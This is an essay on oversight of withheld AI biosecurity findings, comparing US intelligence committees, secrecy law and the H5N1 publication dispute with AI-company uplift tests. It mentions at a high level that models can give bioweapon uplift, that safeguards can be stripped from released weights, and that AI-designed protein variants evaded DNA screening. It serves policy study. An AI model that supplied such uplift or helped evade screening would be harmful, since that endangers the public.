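# Classified intelligence and hazardous AI biosecurity findings: where the oversight comparison fails and what still carries over

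## Secret intelligence, withheld biology findings and why they are compared

Companies that build large AI models test whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon, and they monitor their services for customers who may be trying to make one. Some of the resulting evidence would be dangerous to publish. For example, a transcript in which a model guides a beginner past a failed step in growing a virus is good evidence that the model can do this, but it gives every reader the same guidance. Companies and biosecurity researchers working on the same questions therefore sometimes announce a conclusion but withhold some or all of the evidence for it. Such a result is a *withheld finding*. They withhold the evidence because it poses an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from the spread of true information, in this case information that could help someone cause biological harm.

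Legislators and voters still have to judge such findings. One proposal is to copy an arrangement that the US Congress set up for spy agencies in the 1970s, in which a small group of elected members sees the secret evidence and tells everyone else whether it is sound.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Biological misuse is one of its seven subjects. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company stopped some scientists out of caution because it could not determine whether their work was legitimate. Research that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a pathogen. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* described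 the same cases as researchers using the models "to develop biological weapons", a much stronger claim than Anthropic had made. An outsider trying to settle what the scientists were doing would want the full record of what they asked and what Claude answered, which is the kind of material a company has most reason to withhold.

### What the evidence consists of

Records of misuse like these are one kind of finding. The others come from deliberate tests. In a benchmark, testers give a model a fixed set of questions and count the right answers. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model, which produces transcripts and an expert's judgement of how serious they are. An uplift study is a trial in which some participants work with the model and others work without it. The difference between their results is the *uplift*, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model.

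Some parts of this material are more hazardous than others. For example, a single benchmark question may name a virus and a technique, even though the benchmark score gives an attacker almost nothing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts the material by who should see it. The public would get the research question, the general type of test, the background of any human participants, the headline results, the study's limitations and a sample question with its dangerous details removed before release (*redaction*). Trusted networks, meaning government agencies, other developers and vetted researchers, would also see detailed methods and fully specified threat models, which set out how an attack might go. Only those who need it to act would get information about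 how to exploit a particular model, at least until the developer had fixed the weakness or a set period had passed (the brief gives twelve months as an example).

The Forum calls these recommendations preliminary. The brief reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since outsiders need to examine that claim. But when a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond an overall risk level. Under these recommendations, the public record would contain the least detail about the findings most likely to persuade a legislature to act.

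AI developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information. The Frontier Model Forum lists "proprietary concerns" alongside misuse risk as grounds for keeping training data private, and it would withhold some custom-built benchmarks because they are commercial property. An outsider who sees a gap in a report cannot tell whether information was left out for safety or commercial reasons.

Someone who has seen withheld evidence can say publicly whether it supports the claim based on it, without publishing the evidence itself. Such a statement is an *attestation*. In the United States, the best-known institutions that make attestations are the Senate and House select committees that oversee the intelligence agencies.

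### How Congress came to vouch for secret evidence

For almost thirty years after Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947, hardly anyone in Congress knew enough about it to vouch for it. *The Senate Creates the Select Committee on Intelligence* (Senate Historical Office, 2026) describes how two Senate subcommittees oversaw the agency in its early years. They met rarely and in private, typically with only the chairman and the CIA director present, and kept no records. Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a proper oversight committee in 1953, after six months in the Senate, and kept proposing it. In 1956 the Senate voted him down 59 to 27, with ten of his co-sponsors switching sides. The senior chairmen who maintained the existing arrangement argued that Congress already knew as much as it needed to.

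A scandal changed the vote. In December 1974 The New York Times reported that the CIA had violated its charter by running a large domestic surveillance operation against antiwar and civil rights activists. The Senate set up a special committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate, and it published six volumes in April 1976. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) recounts that President Gerald Ford had wanted the committee to release only a summary, but it published the findings anyway. On May 19, 1976 the Senate voted 72 to 22 to create its permanent committee (Kaiser, *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, 1978). The House created its own in 1977.

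The agency itself saw something to gain from oversight. Nine days after the Senate vote, the CIA (1976) summarised its views in a memorandum to the White House, a working draft that the director, George H. W. Bush, had not yet reviewed. The memorandum quotes Bush telling senators that oversight would help the agency keep the public's trust. It adds that the old subcommittees had a reputation for not doing their job, so they were "not in a position to defend intelligence agencies" even against ridiculous charges. A new committee, whose members had no part in that past, could become "a powerful defender". This reasoning applies well beyond the CIA, because an endorsement helps the holder of a secret only if people believe the endorser might have refused it.

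The committees ordinarily hear testimony in closed session and read classified reports. *Classification* is the US government's legal system for restricting information whose release would damage national security. The Senate committee must report to the full Senate at least quarterly, and it may publish unclassified versions of the reports the agencies send it each year. Four features distinguish this oversight from a private briefing.

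*Statutory access* is a legal right to see evidence without the holder's consent. Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the President must keep both congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and the need to protect secrets does not authorize the executive to withhold information from them. *Clearance* is a government decision that a person may be trusted with classified information. Committee staff must have a clearance and swear to keep the committee's secrets, while members have access because of their office.

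*Bipartisanship* means that both parties see the same evidence and share control of the body that examines it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's founding resolution, which the committee prints with its rules, gives the majority party only one more seat than the minority and requires the vice chairman to come from the minority. The House committee shares control less evenly. *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (Halchin and Kaiser, 2012), a Congressional Research Service report, describes a House committee with twelve majority seats, eight minority seats and no minority vice chairman.

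The last feature, *publication authority*, is the power to release a finding, or a judgement on it, over the holder's objection. The Senate committee can vote to publish classified information. If the President objects in writing within five days, the question can go to the full Senate, which may still approve the release. Halchin and Kaiser write that the committee appeared never to have disclosed such information on its own.

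### The case for the comparison

The argument for treating withheld biology findings in a similar way appears briefly in the comments under *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a long post on the discussion site LessWrong. The post asks whether the risk of bioterrorism justifies restricting open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. It tests the biological citations in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, against two principles. The first requires evidence that a model supplies information people could not easily get elsewhere. The second requires evidence that lack of this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon, since the hard part might be laboratory work or materials.

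None of the citations passed. The best, in the post's assessment, were statements by Anthropic, which had asked biosecurity experts to spend more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. The company concluded that a model without safeguards could, at the time, help a bad actor work slightly faster than with the internet alone, and that the effect would probably grow within a few years. In its published statement, it did not say how large the effect was or whether anyone had spent 150 hours on the internet for comparison, and nobody outside the company could look at the data.

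A commenter who disclosed working at SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, agreed that none of the papers showed current models raising the risk, but thought the post had overlooked evidence that people in this field commonly hold and consider too dangerous to share, such as "realistic paths for non-experts to create 1918 flu today". Their views rest partly on this evidence and partly on what they can show. Someone answered that an organisation that wants laws passed on the strength of secret information is making an extraordinary claim in a democratic society. It ought to be above reproach in its reasoning and funding, and it should invite trusted critics to work with it and pay them for their time. The next person to reply questioned the word "extraordinary" and suggested that this happens fairly often in security, where laws about nuclear secrets or spying rest on what intelligence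 agencies know about the threats.

That reply cites the intelligence precedent but does not propose a committee. The precedent includes one, though, and saying so strengthens the argument. Citizens tolerate some laws whose factual basis they cannot inspect partly because elected members of rival parties can inspect it for them. Very little of this reasoning is specific to intelligence. Biology looks easier in one respect, because a reviewer with the right access can rerun a test on the same model, whereas a senator who reads a report from a human source abroad cannot question the source again.

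The secret part of the case for a policy may also be small. The same thread contains an argument for making developers liable for harm if they release a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and alter it. The argument is that raw models will soon offer help that passes both of the post's principles, if they do not already; that safeguards may keep that help from users; that anyone holding the weights can remove the safeguards; and that liability would push developers to estimate the danger properly before release. The commenter thought that only the first step drew on information too hazardous to publish, so people can debate the rest openly. If that is right, an attestation would need to cover only one narrow question, and lawmakers would not have to take the whole policy on trust.

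The objection in the thread is that the public cannot check any of this. The SecureBio commenter concedes a mild version, that a person who has misread an example they think too dangerous to share "is still wrong". That person may be acting in good faith, but secrecy keeps away the people who would have caught the mistake. Another commenter put the objection more harshly, citing Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction and arguing that when a ruling elite wants secret information to justify a law, the information will appear.

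Both congressional intelligence committees had existed for a quarter of a century when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, so the episode is as much a reason for caution about committees as about secret evidence in general. When a reviewer attests to a secret finding, the public trusts the reviewer instead of the holder of the secret. This is an improvement only if the reviewer could find an error and would be free to announce it.

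### Three claimed differences

Even if the committees work well for intelligence, similar committees for withheld biology findings could fail. There are three main reasons to think they might, and evidence can support or undermine each one.

First, the secrets differ in kind. Much intelligence secrecy protects *sources and methods*, the people, devices and techniques an agency used to get its information, rather than the information itself. The agency can then often publish the substance and hide how it got it. According to the CIA memorandum, deleting or altering a few words was often enough to make a document releasable. In a biology finding, the substance may be the hazard, and removing it may leave nothing to judge. Some intelligence is also kept secret because its substance is dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*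 (2025) notes that officials may keep information classified past the usual date if it would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Judging how much of a difference remains requires looking at the secrecy rules themselves and at the record of biologists who have had to review results they thought too dangerous to print.

It also matters who holds the evidence. The duty in Title 50 falls on the President, and the Senate resolution applies to federal departments and agencies. Neither text gives the committees a standing right to the results when a company tests its own model with its own money. Whether Congress could get those results by other means is partly a question of law, but it also depends on practice. Some AI companies have agreed to let in outside reviewers, and what those reviewers were able to see and publish gives some idea of how much voluntary access reveals when no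 statute requires it.

The third claim, that commercial interests distort findings in ways agency interests do not, is the hardest to assess. A reassuring result clears a company's own model for sale, but an alarming one may also help the company if it leads to restrictions on competing free models, so readers cannot assume that companies understate the danger. Agencies were never disinterested either. According to the Senate Historical Office, Senator Abraham Ribicoff defended the Senate committee's original eight-year limit on membership by warning that members might otherwise become "apologists for the intelligence apparatus". Theory can help assess how much an interested party's assurance is worth and when a reviewer adds to it. Checking whether companies have distorted their findings requires comparing their disclosures with what outside reviewers concluded from the same evidence.

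## What secrecy law protects: sources, methods and dangerous content

American secrecy law protects some dangerous technical content as well as the origins of information. Since the 1940s, officials have had the power to restrict such content, in some cases even when the person who wrote it had never worked for the government. If the law protected only origins, a committee built to review intelligence would offer little guidance on hazardous biology.

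### The classification order

American officials classify most secrets under an executive order, which a later president can replace. The current one is Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). It was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, cited it in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the rules.

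Information must meet four conditions to be classified. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must concern at least one of eight listed subjects. The official must also conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

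The ownership condition keeps most withheld AI findings out of the classification system. When a company tests its own model with its own staff and money, the government does not own, commission or control the result, so the result does not qualify, however dangerous it is. When an agency pays for a test under contract, the result is produced for the government and meets the condition. A contractor or grantee who comes across something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Classified testing of AI models for the government also meets the condition.

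The order's list of subjects gives less support to the claimed difference. One entry covers intelligence activities, sources and methods, and codes. Another covers the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, which the order defines through a statute that includes biological weapons. A third covers scientific matters that relate to national security. The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that meets the standard. This would matter for AI because one worry is that models can assemble scattered public facts into something more useful. So if the government owned a hazardous biology finding, it could classify the finding to protect the content itself.

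Officials may not classify basic scientific research information that is "not clearly related to the national security". The clause helps a university virologist who studies how a virus enters cells. It does little for a trial that tests whether an AI model helps people make weapons, because the connection with national security is the reason for running the trial.

The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. People who think a secret should be public can ask the agency to review it and then appeal to an interagency panel, whose decisions only the President can overturn. The process is slow. ISOO put the panel's backlog at more than 1,200 appeals, over half of which reached it because an agency had missed a deadline. Still, nobody has a comparable appeal against a company that withholds a finding, and the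 order doesn't stop a company from withholding one because it would help a competitor.

An official who classifies something must also set a date or event for its release. If there is no obvious date, the default is ten years, and the official can extend this to 25. The order gives the longest protection to two kinds of information, which are exempt from these limits: anything that would clearly reveal the identity of a human source, and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Both are exempt again at 50 years, when most other grounds for secrecy run out. At 75 years even this material becomes public unless the agency asks to keep it secret and the appeals panel agrees.

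### How far source protection reaches

The leading case on intelligence sources, the U.S. Supreme Court's *CIA v. Sims* (1985), concerned scientific research. It arose from MKULTRA, a programme the CIA funded between 1953 and 1966 to study chemical, biological and radiological materials that could control human behaviour. At least 185 private researchers at 80 institutions took part, many without knowing who was paying them. Some researchers secretly gave people drugs such as LSD, and at least two people died.

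In 1977 a lawyer, John Sims, and a physician, Sidney Wolfe, requested the surviving records under the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA gave them all the grant proposals and contracts it had, but withheld the names of all the individual researchers and 21 of the institutions. As is standard for intelligence secrets, the public could read what the agency had paid for but could not find out who had done the work. Senators investigating the programme had received the complete list of names and agreed to keep it confidential.

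The dispute was over the meaning of a phrase in the National Security Act of 1947, which made the CIA's director responsible for protecting "intelligence sources and methods". A lower court had limited this protection to sources who would not have helped without a promise of confidentiality. The Supreme Court rejected that limit and held that a source is anyone who provides information the agency needs for its intelligence work, even if the information is public. The justices mainly worried that people would stop talking to the CIA if a judge might later decide that it had not needed to promise them secrecy.

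The Court also allowed the CIA director to withhold the names of the researchers' institutions, because a foreign intelligence service might use them to identify the researchers. The same reasoning covers facts that look harmless. The Court gave the example of an obscure East European technical journal that anyone could subscribe to. If a foreign government learned that the CIA subscribed, the journal might stop being useful.

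*Sims* makes it harder to claim that an agency can usually publish the substance and hide the source. If only three people attended a meeting, an accurate summary of it may identify the one who talked. The agency then has to withhold the substance too, which puts a reviewer of the secret in much the same position as a reviewer of a dangerous biology result. The Court also thought that explaining why information must stay secret could reveal something useful, and it deferred heavily to the director's judgement. Requesters who go to court are therefore unlikely to win, which is a reason to have reviewers who can see the names.

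Some methods are also dangerous content. In July 2026, after President Trump said that one of his officials could declassify whatever he wanted, a former official said that a careless person in that position might expose cyber exploits, damage foreign relationships and get people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). A cyber exploit is a way of breaking into a computer system. An agency keeps an exploit secret so that it can go on using it, but anyone who reads a full description may be able to use it too.

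### Dangerous content in private hands

Congress went further in protecting nuclear weapons information than any president has by executive order. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor created a category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the information or removed it from the category.

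*Security Classification of Information*, Quist's history of the system, identifies two unusual features of Restricted Data. First, information that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment someone thinks of it, without anyone having to decide that it is, so specialists call it "born classified". Second, the government does not have to own the information. A physicist who worked out a weapon design at home, with no access to secret documents, would have created Restricted Data. Quist describes the idea as unique to nuclear information, so an equally dangerous biology result has no such status.

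Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 would have restricted technical information about atomic energy but not basic scientific information. Legislators found it too hard to separate the two, so the final Act controlled both. Anyone drafting a biological equivalent would have the same trouble with vaccine research.

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The editors decided to publish anyway, and the government sued. In *'Born Classified'*, a column written days before the ruling, Goodale (1979) pointed out that the government's theory was new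 because the government did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information or taken it from the government, or even that an official had classified it.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) ordered the magazine not to publish the disputed technical passages. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not publicly available, and that it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by steering it away from dead ends. Biosecurity researchers would now call this uplift. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb also takes a large industrial base and talented scientists. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

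That last argument is weaker for AI and biology. Nobody in the *Progressive* case doubted that hydrogen bombs work, so readers could argue about nuclear secrecy without knowing how to build one. When a biology finding is withheld, people often disagree about whether the danger exists at all, and the technical details are the evidence. The Federation of American Scientists anticipated some of this in a brief that impressed Warren. It suggested that recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms, might someday produce means of destruction that nobody should publish and also raise policy questions that badly needed public discussion.

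Warren also tried to set up a small review body. He had turned down a proposal for a panel of expert witnesses because he thought it would only add to the opinions he already had. He instead offered the parties five mediators: two senior weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a respected lawyer or retired judge as chair. All five would need clearance, and they would have ten days to work through the specific deletions. One side or both declined, and he issued the injunction the same day.

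In June the defendants returned with evidence that the secret was already public. Government reports containing the key concepts had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos Scientific Library for several years because someone had declassified them by mistake. Warren could not tell whether any foreign scientist or agent had read them, and he kept the injunction in place. He also dismissed as speculation recent press articles that touched on the concepts.

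The government lost in practice. It gave up after other newspapers published the information, and the magazine ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), so no appellate court ruled on whether the government can stop private citizens from publishing what they have worked out for themselves. The lawsuit itself had drawn attention to the secret, and the defendants relied on articles that newspaper reporters had written because of the case.

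The other law that reaches private content is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which applies to patent applications. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, defence agencies can inspect an application if the Commissioner of Patents thinks that publishing a privately owned invention might harm national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the Commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and ask for compensation, but may forfeit the claim to a patent by disclosing the invention.

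The government often orders inventions kept secret, though seldom those of private inventors. *Invention Secrecy Activity*, Aftergood's table of Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024, including 356 new ones. None of the new orders applied to private inventors, down from 25 the year before. Most orders have covered inventions developed with government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2016). FAS (2018) called the orders on private inventors constitutionally suspect and noted that the government had not released its criteria. Inventors seldom fight the orders, and the Patent Office estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) that it receives about five petitions a year to rescind one.

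Patent secrecy would cover few AI findings. It applies only when someone files a patent application, and a company has no reason to patent a transcript of its model giving dangerous advice.

On the legal texts alone, the claim that classified intelligence and hazardous biology findings are different kinds of secret is only partly right. The government already keeps some information secret because its content is dangerous, and has claimed the power to do so even when a private citizen wrote it. A hazardous biology finding is more like a nuclear weapon design than a spy's report. The secrets do differ in two ways. None of these laws automatically covers a biology result that a company produces for itself, and what a reviewer can tell the public depends on whether the content or the origin must stay hidden.

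### An intercepted call and a laboratory trial

Suppose an intelligence agency intercepts a call in which a foreign official tells a colleague that a laboratory has begun growing a pathogen for use as a weapon. Obama's order requires the agency to mark which portions of a document are classified. When feasible, the agency must also move a small amount of classified material into a separate addendum or prepare a version for wider circulation. An analyst can therefore write that the government believes the laboratory has begun this work without mentioning the call.

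A senator who has read the transcript can repeat that conclusion in public and say how confident the analysts are and whether the transcript supports it. Voters learn exactly what the foreign government is supposed to have done, but they cannot judge how good the evidence is because they do not know whether it came from the laboratory's director or from someone repeating gossip.

Suppose an AI company runs a trial in which beginners attempt a difficult laboratory step, half of them with help from a model. The beginners with the model do much better. The company can publish where and when it ran the trial, who paid, how many people took part, what training they had and how it assigned them to the two groups. It cannot safely publish what the step was or what advice got people past it.

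A reviewer who has seen everything can say that the company ran the trial properly, that the difference between the groups was large, and that the step is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. Outsiders can check some of this. They can object if each group had only four people, or if the beginners turn out to have been graduate students in virology. But they have to take the reviewer's word that the step is a serious obstacle. Critics have particular reason to doubt that claim, because it is one of the two points on which *Propaganda or Science* found the published evidence lacking.

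The reviewer also has to word the attestation carefully. When Warren refused to lift his injunction, he relied on an earlier appeals court decision that distinguished a writer's guess from a statement by an official in a position to know. Readers discount the rumours that constantly circulate about a weapon, but an official who confirms one tells everybody which to believe. In the same way, a reviewer who announced which laboratory step was the decisive obstacle would help an attacker decide what to work on. The attestation therefore has to be vague about that step, even though the step is what makes the finding important.

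Real cases are less clear-cut than either example. Summarising a call can expose the intercept if few people knew what the official said. AI companies also need to protect the techniques they use to detect misuse, which are something like sources and methods. Still, the contrast fits the best-known dispute over publishing dangerous biology, which concerned two influenza papers in 2011 and 2012. Everyone knew who had done the research, and the argument was over how much of it to publish.

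### Time, rediscovery and repeat tests

The danger in revealing a source often passes as agencies stop using listening devices and move on to new codes. After 25 years, the order lets an agency keep an intelligence method secret only if disclosure would weaken one that is in use, available for use or under development. For weapons of mass destruction, the only test is whether the information would help someone develop, produce or use one. A laboratory procedure that worked 30 years ago may still work today, and it may be more dangerous now if cheaper equipment or better AI models allow more people to follow it. A new vaccine could make it less dangerous.

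Human sources complicate this contrast, because their identities get the same long protection as weapon designs. Some AI findings also stop being dangerous quickly. A trick for getting round one model's safeguards loses most of its value once the developer fixes the weakness, which is why the Frontier Model Forum suggested a time limit for withholding that sort of information. But other findings stay dangerous. Historians can eventually read most intelligence files and find out whether the people who vouched for them were right, whereas a mistaken attestation about a lasting biological hazard may never come to light this way. A company could at least set a date for reconsidering what it withholds, as officials must when they classify something.

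Secrecy about content is also less secure, because other people can discover the same thing. Warren gave the example of G. I. Taylor, a physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Independent discovery is more likely with AI, because several companies train similar models, and a capability that one finds and keeps secret may soon appear in another's.

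Withholding a result can still delay others who could discover it themselves. Quist describes how American scientists, acting without government pressure, decided in 1940 not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Any good physics laboratory could have found this out, but German scientists got their own measurements wrong and rejected graphite. They turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it for their key experiments. Secrecy helped only because the Germans made an error and had no published American figure to alert them to it.

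A reviewer of a biology finding would therefore have to judge how close other people are to the same result, as well as how dangerous it is, and update that judgement as knowledge spreads. Under the executive order, a leak does not automatically declassify a secret, and Warren kept his injunction in place after learning about the library shelves. A company can also keep withholding a result after it has become common knowledge, out of caution or because secrecy is commercially convenient. An outside reviewer could help by announcing when the reason for secrecy no longer applies.

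A result that others can reproduce is also easier to check. Nobody can get the foreign official to repeat the intercepted call, and the agency may not find other evidence of the same fact. If a reviewer doubts a company's trial, a second team can repeat it with the same model and new participants, ideally without knowing what the first team found. If their results agree, the two teams can say so without describing the dangerous step. The repeat trial produces a new measurement, which addresses Warren's worry that more experts would only mean more opinions.

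Some tests are easier to repeat than others. A benchmark costs little to run again. Red-teaming results depend heavily on who does the testing, so two groups of experts may reach different conclusions about the same model. An uplift trial needs new participants, laboratory time and money. The second team also needs the version of the model that the company tested, which may lack its usual safeguards. With every repetition, more people learn the dangerous details. If the original experiment used a dangerous organism, repeating it creates a new risk of an accident, although researchers can sometimes answer the same question with a harmless substitute.

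A repeat test can also be wrong. The German scientists were in effect repeating the American graphite measurement, and they made the mistake. When two teams disagree, somebody has to examine both sets of work. A company should not be able to dismiss an alarming result by finding one competent laboratory that failed to reproduce it.

Some withheld findings come from customers' use of a model rather than from tests. When a company reports that a customer seemed to be using its model to plan a biological weapon, investigators can put the same questions to the model and see whether its answers are dangerous, but this won't show what the customer intended. To check that, someone has to read the original conversation and look for corroboration, much as an intelligence committee would with the telephone call. In this case, the transcript may also be hazardous to read.

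## How biologists have reviewed results too dangerous to print

Biologists had to decide how to handle hazardous results long before AI companies did, usually without any law governing who could see them. The best-documented case began in autumn 2011 with two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nearly all of these people caught the virus from poultry. It does not pass easily between people, and in 2011 nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so.

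The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid several research groups to find out. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Like most scientific papers, both contained enough detail for other specialists to repeat the work.

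### The call for redaction

The government sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of scientists, doctors, lawyers and security specialists that NIH manages. Reviewing individual papers was not officially part of the board's job, but in 2005 it had reviewed two papers on recreating the 1918 flu virus and recommended publishing them in full. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair in 2011, later wished it had spent longer reviewing them.

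Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a feature that first appeared in *Nature*, describes how the review worked. On 12 October 2011, eight board members began receiving the manuscripts by FedEx, with instructions to protect the contents and destroy them afterwards. The other voting members soon joined them, along with about two dozen non-voting members and advisers. They spent five and a half weeks on the papers, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls.

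On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and data, which only approved scientists and health officials would see. This is *controlled access*, the release of hazardous material only to vetted people under set conditions, and the board had never recommended it for a paper before. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, had at first thought redaction was a slippery slope, but the evidence persuaded him that other people could repeat the work too easily.

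The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, accepted the advice and in December asked the journals to follow it. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), from a news service at the University of Minnesota, called the request unprecedented. The request was not binding, because a 1985 presidential directive keeps fundamental research open unless the government classifies it, and nobody had classified these papers. The department had once before tried and failed to persuade a journal not to publish something, but this time both journals agreed to wait.

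### Why controlled access failed

The board's plan depended on getting the missing details to the people who needed them, such as health officials watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but the government had no system for this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government would have had to decide who would store the details, how to vet researchers, and what to do about anyone who passed the details on or published new work that revealed them.

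Export law made this harder. American export rules cover technical information about dangerous pathogens but exempt fundamental research. Research loses that exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. A scientist may then need a licence to share the results with a foreign colleague, even one working in the same American laboratory. Making security review a condition of government grants could have brought much more flu research under these rules.

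NIH's director, Francis Collins, told the board that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective release quickly. Redaction also threatened an international framework that the WHO had completed in 2011 after years of debate, under which countries that supply flu virus samples share in the benefits of the research. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, took redaction to mean that the United States was withholding results from them. If they stopped sending samples, scientists everywhere would find it harder to spot a coming pandemic.

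Some of the information was already circulating, because Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, weeks before the board saw his manuscript. *Nature*'s editors decided that they would not consider redacting key details from any future paper or limiting them to selected readers, while *Science*'s editors supported an international system for giving such details to people with a need to know.

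Controlled access may still have been possible. The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal investment might overcome the problems, and suggested that the existing system for vetting scientists who handle dangerous pathogens could serve as a model. In 2007, the board itself had recommended developing strategies for restricted publication, but its advice was largely ignored because scientists resisted cumbersome new procedures. When the board needed such a system four years later, there wasn't time to build one.

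### The reversal

In February 2012 the WHO held a closed meeting, mostly of academic flu researchers, to discuss the papers. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and explained that their viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets, which not everyone had understood. The participants recommended publishing both papers in full. NIH then asked its board to reconsider.

The board met on 29 and 30 March. Members had two hours to read the revised manuscripts in silence, and they reportedly questioned Fouchier for another two. They also heard from flu experts, public health officials and journal editors, and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that all 18 voting members present supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

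The two sides disagreed about what the manuscript showed. The majority thought Fouchier's virus did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the paper would not help anyone do harm soon. The minority thought the virus appeared as dangerous as the natural strain and called the data "immediately and directly enabling". The majority also expected the findings to improve the monitoring of wild viruses. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently, and that looking for the laboratory changes could distract people from more important ones.

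The reversal is weak evidence that the board had overestimated the danger in November. By March redaction was no longer a practical option, so members had to choose between publishing Fouchier's paper in full and not publishing it at all. Someone who thought the details moderately dangerous could reasonably have voted for redaction in November and publication in March. Keim and several others still said they would have preferred controlled access. The majority also warned the authors not to add information that would let someone build a virus both lethal and airborne, and the whole board thought the government badly needed a secure way to share sensitive results.

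The government accepted the new advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May 2012, and *Science* later published Fouchier's.

### A private gatekeeper

In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a paper with controlled access built in. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous sequences. The paper reported that open-source AI software could design variants of harmful proteins that the screening did not reliably detect. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, helped develop and distribute fixes before announcing the problem.

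Fixing the screening software took much less time than deciding what to publish. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, recalled that the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two and that the team had written a paper within a month. The team then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what the paper should contain. Some of the experts it consulted wanted everything published, while others thought nobody should share such information at all.

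The researchers put what they withheld into three tiers. The lowest contains the AI-designed sequences, the next adds a record of which ones the screening caught, and the highest contains the code. For each tier, they considered how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm and could already use the public tools. This comparison led them to release more than they otherwise would have. *Propaganda or Science* called for the same comparison in claims about AI models.

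The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation, keeps the withheld material. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how to apply for it. Researchers give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. IBBIS gives unsuccessful applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they think it has made a mistake. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. The scheme also includes provisions for releasing material when the danger has passed and for handing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes.

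This arrangement avoided some of the problems that the government could not solve in 2012. The screening companies had their fixes before publication, so the people who most urgently needed the information already had it. No country had supplied virus samples in return for a share of the results, and a nonprofit could act as gatekeeper without the government deciding which foreign scientists to trust. The penalties are weaker, though, because breaking a non-disclosure agreement is a breach of contract, while leaking classified information can lead to prison.

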